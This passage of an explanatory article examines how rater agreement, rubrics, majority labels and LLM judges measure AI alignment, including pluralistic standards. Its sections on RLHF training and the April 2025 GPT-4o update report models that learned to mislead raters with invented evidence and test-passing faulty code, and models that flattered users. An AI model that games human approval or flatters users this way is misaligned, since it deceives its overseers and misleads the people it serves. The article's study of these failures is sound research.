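A developer can also raise agreement by removing comparisons on which raters often disagree. If InstructGPT's raters follow the all-or-nothing pattern, removing the comparisons on which they choose at random would raise agreement from 72.6 to 100 percent and discard 55 percent of the data. A reward model's score would rise from 72.4 to 99.6 percent without any improvement in the model.

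In practice, the developer sees only a few votes per comparison and can't be sure which comparisons split the rater pool evenly. The table shows what happens if four raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps only the comparisons on which all four agree. In the uniform pattern, the rater pool splits 84 to 16 on every comparison.

| | All-or-nothing pattern | Uniform pattern |
|---|---|---|
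| Comparisons kept | 52% | 49% |
| A new rater matches the original four | 93% | 84% |
| Two new raters match each other | 93% | 73% |

In the uniform pattern, the comparisons the filter keeps are just as divisive as those it drops, and the four raters just happened to agree on the ones it keeps. The original raters agree on every kept comparison in both patterns, so telling the patterns apart requires new raters.

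The effect of dropping an evenly split comparison depends on why raters were split. Little is lost if the two outputs were nearly identical. But if half the raters wanted religious comfort and half wanted a secular reply, dropping the comparison removes a prompt on which the model's answer matters to users. A model can then score very well on the remaining data while always giving one of these groups the answer it dislikes.

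### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into narrower ones by listing criteria or describing what each score means. For example, raters might check whether a medical answer mentions a drug's main side effect instead of deciding which answer is better. Careful raters should rarely disagree about whether the side effect is mentioned.

Narrow criteria can make a language model grader very consistent with itself. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a test in which a model checked three times whether a response met a particular criterion. The datasets included medical and scientific questions, and all three verdicts matched in 96.2 percent of cases. This is evidence of reliability, not validity, because a grader that makes the same mistake every time is consistent too. The model also found the criterion met in most of its checks, which makes matching verdicts more likely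 by chance.

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of help that goes beyond what a user asked for, compares human grades with GPT-5.4's. Human raters used a rubric to grade outputs as fail, partial or pass, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69. Agreement was highest where the rubric referred to concrete details of the conversation. On 45 items with at least three human ratings, the majority grade matched GPT-5.4's on 29 (64.4 percent) and was within one step of it on 42 (93.3 percent). On the other three, one grade was a pass and the other a fail.

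The alpha of 0.69 can't be used as a threshold for the 64.4 percent, because alpha corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, and the percentage does neither. People were more lenient than GPT-5.4 on 11 of the 16 items where they differed and harsher on the other 5, but 16 items are too few to establish that the grader is too strict.

A rubric can also hide disagreement. Suppose all raters agree that one answer is more complete and the other is easier to read. They could still disagree about which is better. If the rubric gives completeness 60 percent of the weight, the first answer wins, but only because the rubric's author decided that completeness matters more.

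The safety researchers in TASTE agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion, even though they had a detailed rubric from the start, with a description of each score and advice on which faults to ignore. They had to decide for themselves how to weigh a proposal's general direction against its methods, and a fifth of their disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's qualities.

The same rubric helped most models. Fable 5's score, for example, rose from 46 to 60 percent. But the models often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the rubric told raters not to do. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the accuracy of five models rose by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a prompt.

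### Using the majority of several raters

Many developers collect several labels per comparison and use the majority label as the correct answer. Random mistakes then partly cancel out. If a share p of the pool prefers one output, the majority of three raters chooses that output with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three choose it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. When the pool splits 84 to 16, the result is about 93 percent. When the pool splits evenly, it is still 50 percent.

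The table applies this to raters who agree 72.6 percent of the time. The middle columns show the highest score a model can reach against the majority of each panel.

| Raters per panel | Ceiling, all-or-nothing pattern | Ceiling, uniform pattern | Two panels agree, uniform pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 72.6% | 92.8% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 96.6% | 93.5% |
| 9 | 72.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

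In the all-or-nothing pattern, two panels of any size would agree 72.6 percent of the time, because adding raters who choose at random does not produce a preference. Comparing two panels therefore shows whether extra raters help. With panels of three, agreement near 87 percent would mean that most comparisons have a real majority preference, and agreement near 73 percent would mean that many have none.

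Adding raters also changes a model's score even when the model stays the same. In the uniform pattern, a reward model that matches single raters 72.4 percent of the time matches the majority of three about 78.5 percent of the time. The ceiling rises by more, so the gap between the model and the ceiling grows from 11 to 14 percentage points.

The range can be wide in practice. *PriorProof* (2026) introduces a score for how novel a mathematical proof's technique is and compares it with the choices of three raters on 76 pairs. All three raters agreed on 49 pairs (64.5 percent), which corresponds to an agreement rate of about 76 percent. The ceiling against a majority of three is then between 76 and 95 percent. The score matched the majority on 53 pairs (69.7 percent), so it could be about 7 to 25 points below the ceiling, and the small sample adds further uncertainty.

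When preferences genuinely differ, a majority label shows which output most people prefer, while a single rater's choice shows only what that rater prefers. In the uniform pattern, a model could match the majority of nine raters 99 percent of the time, and on each comparison 16 percent of people would still prefer the other output.

Adding raters also helps little when agreement starts near chance. Researchers in TASTE agreed 53 percent of the time before discussion. At that rate, two panels would need about 20 members each to agree 77 percent of the time, even in the uniform pattern.

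### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Every extra label on one comparison uses money that could pay for a new comparison. For a win rate, new comparisons are the better purchase. Let B be the total number of votes, K the number of raters per comparison, A the agreement rate and V the variance of the split across comparisons. If no rater votes more than once, the sampling variance of the win rate is

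(K × V + (1 − A)/2) / B

For a fixed total number of votes, the estimate of a system's win rate has the smallest variance when each comparison gets only one vote. Suppose a system wins 71 percent of votes, raters agree 72.6 percent of the time and the developer can collect 1,000 votes. With one vote on each of 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±2.8 points. With ten votes on each of 100 comparisons, it is about ±5.6 points. The two designs are equally precise only if the system has the same chance of winning a vote on every comparison.

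*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with experiments on ranking systems. Rating a set of documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Developers who want to know how opinion is split need more raters per item. If a pool is evenly split between two answers, the observed share choosing each answer is off by an average of 19 percentage points with five raters, 12 with ten and 4 with a hundred.

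Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice with a simulator, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They fitted it to five real datasets on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to produce ratings for two models, one of them deliberately worse, and checked how reliably thousands of combinations of budget and raters per item detected the difference.

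The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority label, the study recommends many items with a few raters each. For measures that compare a model's whole distribution of answers with people's, it recommends fewer items and generally more than ten raters per item, whereas developers commonly use three to five. About 1,000 ratings were often enough if divided well, which means 100 items at ten raters each. Even many more ratings could give unreliable results if they were divided poorly.

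*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. This doesn't contradict the formula for win rates, which applies to a simple average of votes and not to measures that depend on how votes split within each item.

These calculations are too optimistic if the same people rate many items. A strict rater is strict on every item, so 100 ratings from that person provide less information than one rating from each of 100 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits increased both the necessary budget and the best number of raters per item. For one measure of error, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, the chatbot-safety data,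 and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. TASTE has a similar weakness. Having the same ten researchers judge more proposals would make the models' scores more precise, but would not show whether other safety researchers share those ten researchers' taste.

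## When raters agree and are still wrong, and when averages hide serious errors

Raters can agree because they share a mistaken preference, whether they are ten safety researchers or ten thousand crowdworkers. Agreement measures reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result. It does not measure validity, which is whether those measurements capture what the developer wants to know. High agreement rules out a good deal of random error, but raters may still be responding to the wrong thing.

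Suppose one output in every pair is factually correct, and in 80 percent of pairs it is also the more confident one. The table compares two groups of raters. Those in the first group check the facts, and each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Those in the second group always choose the more confident output.

| | Raters who check facts | Raters who trust confidence |
|---|---|---|
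| Two raters agree | 82% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 1 |
| One rater is correct | 90% | 80% |
| Majority of nine is correct | 99.9% | 80% |

If a developer replaced the fact-checkers with the other group, agreement, kappa and test-retest consistency would all rise while accuracy fell. The agreement ceiling would rise to 100 percent, and a reward model could reach it by learning to recognize confidence. Adding raters removes independent mistakes but not a bias they all share.

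The same agreement rate can therefore occur at very different levels of accuracy. Two raters agree equally often whether 84 percent of the pool chooses the correct output or the wrong one. On questions with a right answer, InstructGPT's agreement rate could occur with an average accuracy as low as 16.4 percent.

### Confident wording and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording misleads real raters. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each output and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how many outputs each group marked as containing factual errors, excluding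 refusals.

| Style of output | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures come from at most about 60 outputs per style, so each has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, and the researchers were testing their own hypothesis. Even so, the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in assertive outputs.

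Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, the researchers sometimes paired an output with one written for a different prompt, and raters scored the mismatched output lower more than 97 percent of the time.

The level of agreement in that experiment did not reveal the problem either. For factual errors, raters scored 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure, and Hosking and colleagues describe that as good. But when one label is rare, AC1 can be high even if raters flag errors at random. Two raters who each flagged a random 16 percent of outputs would score about 0.63, so the raters in the experiment may have agreed mostly that errors were uncommon.

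### Training a model on raters' approval

A shared bias does more damage once developers train a model on it, because the model can learn to produce whatever raters wrongly approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 people read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

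The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and, separately, a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
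|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones.

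In the programming data, reliability was also higher than validity. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the truth were the only thing linking two raters' verdicts, their correlation would be about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The other 0.39 must come from something else the raters shared, such as relying on the same kinds of simple tests.

The models had only 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But the reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

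### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which millions of people used. It finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

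Before the release, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version. The users seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. Testing with more users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, but would not have revealed what was wrong with it.

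The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over such problems even when user tests look good.

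### Whether users prefer sycophantic models

Later research has found the same conflict between approval and other goals. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The researchers separately tested how accurate each version was when a user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

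The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9 percent of the time under this pressure, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for one told to agree with users. Yet people's average satisfaction with the accurate version was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. They also rated the accurate version less respectful than any other.

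These results don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy test and the policy discussions were separate tasks, and the accurate version's tone may have put people off more than its disagreement did. The two versions with sycophantic instructions were also no more popular than the version without such instructions, which was already agreeable.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked to three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another system to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

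People can prefer sycophantic responses that have bad effects their ratings don't measure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses 9 percent higher in quality, but they were also 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship.

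Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They also did so when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it. User ratings can't reflect harms that users haven't noticed.

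### What preference data still measures

Preferences are still useful despite these problems. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, six of ten types of error affected raters' overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The four types that had no effect were the rarest, each appearing in less than 1 percent of outputs. OpenAI also considers user ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

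Reward models don't necessarily favor the harmful patterns that users approve of, either. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite the harmful patterns described above. This didn't make those patterns much more or less common.

Preference data also shows a weaker pull toward agreeing with users than the sycophancy studies might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched the majority judgment of three people on 92 percent of a test set.

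| Data | All claims | False or wrong moral claims | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot replies | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This is good evidence against raters simply rewarding flattery. But Chatbot Arena's 8.6-point average hides a preference almost three times as strong for responses that endorse a mistaken moral claim, and twice as strong when the stakes are high. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement nearly disappears at high stakes. A developer who saw only the first column would think the two datasets were similar.

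### How an average can hide safety failures

The same thing can happen when developers score an LLM judge by its average agreement with raters. Suppose 5 percent of comparisons are safety-critical, such as a choice between a safe and a dangerous drug dose, and every rater judges them correctly. Raters split 84 to 16 on each of the other comparisons, as in the uniform pattern for InstructGPT.

The table shows two hypothetical judges. Judge 1 gets every safety-critical comparison wrong and does as well as possible on the rest. Judge 2 gets every safety-critical comparison right but predicts ordinary preferences less well than Judge 1.

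| | Two raters | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical comparisons (5%) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Other comparisons (95%) | 72.6% | 83.6% | 75% |
| All comparisons | 74.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |

Judge 1 has the highest overall score, so a developer who chose a judge by that score would pick the one that always prefers the dangerous dose. Its score is also more than 5 points above the agreement between raters, so it could pass a test of whether a judge can replace a person.

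Judge 1's total failure on safety costs it only 5 points, while its skill at predicting ordinary preferences gives it an 11-point advantage over a second rater on everything else. If s is the share of safety-critical comparisons, its score is at least as high as the agreement between raters whenever

0.836(1 − s) ≥ s + 0.726(1 − s)

which holds for any s up to about 9.9 percent. Serious failures are often much rarer than that. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that even the most common severe risk they looked for, that of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. A judge that missed every such case would lose less than 0.1 points on a representative sample.

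### LLM judges and clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*), a study of medical advice in Rwanda, found judges whose failures an average would hide. The study used questions from community health workers, each with one answer from a Rwandan clinician and up to five from language models. Six other Rwandan clinicians scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm, local context and demographic bias. Two of them scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five language models scored the same answers on the same criteria.

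The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95 percent probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on 3, GPT-5 on 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 and GPT-OSS on none. Combining the judges' scores, weighted to fit the clinicians' scores as closely as possible, raised the best result only to 5.

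Claude looked more accurate when its scores were averaged over all criteria than it did on individual criteria, because it was slightly too lenient on some and slightly too harsh on others, and these errors partly canceled out. On average, its odds of giving a higher score than the clinicians were 0.88 to 1, close to the even odds that would mean no difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to count as equivalent. The averages did reveal that GPT-5 was much too harsh and Gemini much too lenient.

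The clinicians thought some answers were biased by demographic characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity, but every judge gave nearly all of them a perfect score. Combining judges could not correct this, because they all made the same error.

The judges also agreed with each other more than with the clinicians. The average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. By Krippendorff's alpha, the clinicians agreed slightly more than the judges did (0.55 against 0.50), so whether the judges were more consistent than the clinicians depends on the measure. With either measure, the judges' agreement with each other would be a poor reason to trust them on demographic bias.

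The clinicians may have shared a bias too, since they favored answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favored answers from its own family of models. Williams and colleagues point out that a judge could disagree with clinicians because the judge is right, and the study had no independent standard of correctness to settle this. The results may also depend on the criteria. In OpenAI's HealthBench, where clinicians wrote specific yes-or-no criteria for each case, GPT-4.1 matched people on all 34 criteria tested.

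### Reporting agreement by unanimity and stakes

To reveal such failures, developers need to report agreement separately for comparisons on which raters are unanimous and for those where a mistake would be serious. The table gives both figures for Judge 1 from the safety example, counting a comparison as unanimous when all four raters agree.

| Comparisons | Share of data | Judge 1's score | Highest possible score |
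|---|---|---|---|
| All, against one rater | 100% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Four raters unanimous | 51% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Safety-critical | 5% | 0% | 100% |

A score of 90 percent on the unanimous comparisons would look good to anyone who did not know that nearly 100 percent was possible. Four raters often agree by chance, so safety-critical cases make up only about a tenth of the unanimous comparisons. Using more raters would raise that share, but labeling comparisons by their stakes reveals errors on the safety-critical ones immediately.

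Developers should label the stakes of each comparison before they see any scores, based on the prompt and the possible consequences of a bad answer. Otherwise they may be tempted to label a comparison low-stakes because the judge got it wrong.

High-stakes comparisons also need a larger sample than random sampling would give them. In this example, a random set of 500 comparisons would contain about 25 high-stakes ones. A judge that got all 25 right could still have a true error rate as high as 11 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 high-stakes comparisons without a mistake.

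Separate scores show where a judge disagrees with the raters, but not where the raters are wrong. For high-stakes comparisons, developers therefore need a standard that does not depend on quick human judgments, such as the results of a program's full set of tests or the findings of experts given unlimited time to check the facts. They should also read the cases where a judge contradicts a unanimous panel, since every rater may have been wrong in some of them.

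## Which standard of alignment to use when raters differ

Careful people who agree on all the facts may still want different answers. A developer then has to decide whose choices a system should match, and a system can do well by one standard and badly by another. Five standards are in use:

- **Match the majority:** give the answer that most raters prefer.
- **Pass as one more rater:** agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.
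- **Reproduce the distribution of views:** give or predict each answer as often as people choose it.
- **Satisfy each user or group separately:** do well by everyone's own preferences, not only on average.
- **Follow a written specification:** comply with a published description of how the system should behave, even where some raters would prefer something else.

### A pool divided 80 to 20

Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to group X and 20 percent to group Y. In every comparison, everyone in group X prefers one output and everyone in group Y prefers the other. As with any 80 to 20 split, two random raters agree 68 percent of the time and the agreement ceiling is 80 percent. The table shows how often four predictors match the raters' choices.

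| Predictor | Group X | Group Y | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks X's choice | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Picks X's choice 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows each rater's group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Among predictors that do not know who is asking, overall accuracy favors the one that ignores group Y completely.

### Matching the majority

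Most preference training aims, often implicitly, at the majority or average preference. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats differences between people as noise. Omar and colleagues, who developed AltRA-Test, defend a similar aim for most labeling work. They argue that training or testing a model usually requires one target per item, so what matters is the signal that raters share. This argument is good when disagreement comes from rater error, because a majority vote cancels out independent mistakes.

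When preferences really differ, the majority standard can fail the same people every time. A model that always picks group X's choice reaches the ceiling of 80 percent but gives members of group Y the output they like less in every comparison. A developer might reply that a product needs some default and that any other would disappoint more people. This argument is reasonable for something like answer length, which users can change with a short request. It is less convincing when users can't change the default or when a bad answer does the minority serious harm.

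The agreement ceiling fits this standard well, since a model that reaches it matches the majority's choice wherever there is one. But the ceiling is a poor threshold for calling a system aligned, because it falls as more people disagree with the majority. In a pool that splits 60 to 40, a model reaches the ceiling with only 60 percent agreement, and it disappoints twice as many people as in the example.

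### Passing as one more rater

AltRA-Test applies this standard to LLM judges by replacing one member of a human panel with the judge. In a panel of three from the example pool, a judge that always picks group X's choice passes easily. It raises average agreement from 68 to 76 percent, because the two pairs that include the judge each agree 80 percent of the time. A judge that always picks group Y's choice would lower average agreement to 36 percent and fail.

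The stricter version of the test also fails judges that raise agreement too much, so it would fail the majority predictor. The raters' alpha is 0.36, so the test allows a change of up to 0.064 in either direction, and the majority predictor raises alpha by 0.16. The predictor that picks X's choice 80 percent of the time leaves alpha unchanged, so it passes.

Even that predictor doesn't behave like a real person, because every rater in the pool would give the same answer if asked twice, while the predictor would repeat its answer only 68 percent of the time. To imitate a rater, it would have to choose a group at the start and stick with it. A developer can detect the difference by repeating questions, but not by measuring agreement with other raters.

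A larger problem is that a deployed model has far more influence than one more rater. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters with judges, who also have to apply broad principles to particular cases. Legal precedents develop slowly, so courts have time to review and correct them, but a model can repeat a questionable choice across millions of conversations at once. A model can also agree with raters as well as they agree with each other by sharing their mistakes.

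Supporters of the test can reply that it was never meant to certify a system as aligned. Omar and colleagues say that it evaluates whether a model can replace a human rater, and they recommend reporting the human agreement rate alongside the verdict. For deciding whether a model can do a rater's job, the threshold is the agreement rate (68 percent in the example) minus whatever margin the developer allows. That threshold doesn't apply to a system that answers the public, because few people would want one randomly chosen rater to answer everyone.

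### Reproducing the distribution of views

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. This standard is useful for simulating a survey or for a judge that should report how people would split.

Accuracy is the wrong measure for this goal. If a share p of raters prefers the first output and a model picks that output with probability q, its expected accuracy is

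pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is 0.8, this rises steadily from 20 percent at q = 0 to 80 percent at q = 1. The model always scores higher by moving toward the majority's choice, so the measure rewards hiding the minority's view.

The Brier score and log loss remove that incentive. Both are proper scoring rules, so a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. The table shows the average scores in the example; lower is better for both.

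| Stated probability of X's choice | Accuracy of the likelier choice | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | Infinite |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The correction works only if the model states a probability. If it instead picks one choice at random in proportion to the split and gives only that answer, its Brier score is 0.32, worse than every row in the table.

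Chat models usually produce answers rather than probabilities, but a developer can ask for two independent answers and calculate

2 × (agreement with a rater) − (agreement with itself)

The majority predictor scores 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.60. The proportional predictor scores 2 × 0.68 − 0.68, or 0.68, and the coin toss scores 0.50. On each comparison, the expected score equals the raters' agreement rate minus 2(q − p)², where p is the share of raters who prefer a given response and q is the probability the model assigns to that preference. A model therefore does best when q equals p. The score equals 1 minus twice the Brier score.

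So the agreement rate is an exact maximum under this standard. No model can average more than 0.68 in the example or 0.726 with InstructGPT's raters, and only a model that reproduces every split among the raters can reach these maximums.

Training on preferences tends to move models away from this goal. Language models first learn to predict text with log loss, which is lowest when the probability of each continuation matches how often people write it. A reward model can represent an 80 to 20 split between raters as a score difference of about 1.4, but reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward the higher-scoring output.

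Sorensen and colleagues found evidence of this in 2024 by comparing models' answers to international survey questions with people's. On their scale, 0 means identical distributions of answers, and Americans and Japanese were 0.26 apart. Llama 2 13B was 0.37 from Americans before alignment training and 0.53 after, and Gemma 7B went from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance grew for almost all the models they tested, though these models are now old.

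Someone also has to choose which population's views to reproduce, and a chatbot used around the world has no obvious one. Reproducing all of a population's views would mean reproducing harmful ones. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that systems should not surface or act on every preference people express. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first deciding which answers are reasonable and then reproducing the distribution among those.

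Someone asking for advice may also be badly served by an answer drawn at random from other people's opinions. A model could instead present the main reasonable views together, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. This approach risks false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a widely held one. Stating how much support each view has would help, if the model has that information.

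A model with the best possible score can predict what people think but may not use that ability well, so the maximum score can't serve as a threshold for alignment either.

### Satisfying each group or user separately

The simplest way to apply this standard is to report every group's score. In the example, the majority predictor scores 80 percent overall, but 100 percent for X and 0 percent for Y. The separate scores make it clear that the system does not work for everyone.

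To do this, researchers need to know who gave each rating. DICES, a chatbot-safety dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, has ratings from large, demographically varied panels. In its smaller part, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations. PRISM, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to survey answers about each person. The more recent Community Alignment dataset added replies written to express different values.

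DICES also shows why the breakdown matters, since most of the judges that passed AltRA-Test on these conversations failed with one group of raters.

#### Choosing how much each group counts

Unless a system knows who is asking, someone has to decide how to weigh the groups. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets developers make this choice openly. Its model predicts how each rater would label an item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people from one group and six from another, and the system combines the labels predicted for jurors from those groups. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14 percent of a classifier's decisions. In the example, a proportional jury of 12 would have nine or ten members from X, and Y would need at least seven seats to win a vote.

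Sorensen and colleagues describe a more general approach, which combines people's satisfaction u into one number:

w = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The parameter α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. At α = 0, w is the plain average. As α grows, w approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person.

Suppose X's favorite output gives members of X a satisfaction of 1 and members of Y 0, while a compromise gives everyone 0.7. For α below 1, X's favorite scores 0.8^(1/(1 − α)), while the compromise scores 0.7 for any α. X's favorite wins only if α is below about 0.37. A developer can't determine from agreement data which value of α is fair.

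The calculation also shows a limit of preference comparisons. If raters see only X's favorite and Y's favorite, a score based on their choices can't show that a compromise would satisfy both groups reasonably well. Sorensen and colleagues mention a DeepMind model trained to write consensus statements, which people preferred to statements written by individuals.

A standard reward model would not reveal the conflict in the example, because it gives each output a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the link between preference training and the Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning instead. Their reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each output, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree strongly about it. A developer can then favor outputs for which even the low end of the range is acceptable. In their experiments,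 choosing outputs this way made models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

#### Which groups to use

Demographic groups may not explain the disagreement. Suppose that in every comparison, 82 percent of X and 72 percent of Y prefer the same output. The pool still splits 80 to 20 and raters still agree 68 percent of the time, but knowing a rater's group no longer improves the best prediction. The minority includes people from both groups, so the system would have to learn about each of them individually.

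Sorensen and colleagues warn that using broad groups also encourages stereotypes, since a model told to answer for a nationality may ignore the differences within it. Letting users state what they want avoids some of this stereotyping, but it doesn't settle which requests a system should refuse, and users can ask for flattery.

Small groups are also expensive to study. In the example, a comparison needs 15 randomly chosen raters to include an average of three from group Y, and 30 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least three. Recruiting directly from Y is cheaper if the developer already knows that the group matters.

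A model that matches a group's answers may not have adopted the group's standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied whether language models follow the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended process. Such models could give different answers on new cases.

Each group has its own agreement ceiling, which is more informative than the ceiling for the whole pool. A score of 70 percent may be close to the best possible for one group and far below it for another. A developer could require a system to come within a few points of every group's ceiling, but this may be impossible if the system gives everyone the same answer. In the example, each group's ceiling is 100 percent, yet no single policy can score above 50 percent with both groups. The ceilings show how large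 the conflict is, but the developer still has to decide how to handle it.

### Following a written specification

A developer can also judge outputs by whether they follow written rules instead of by which ones people prefer. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends a written document as a public reference point that people can understand, criticize and help improve. People can't do this with raters' unstated preferences. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model critiques and compares outputs using a written list of principles.

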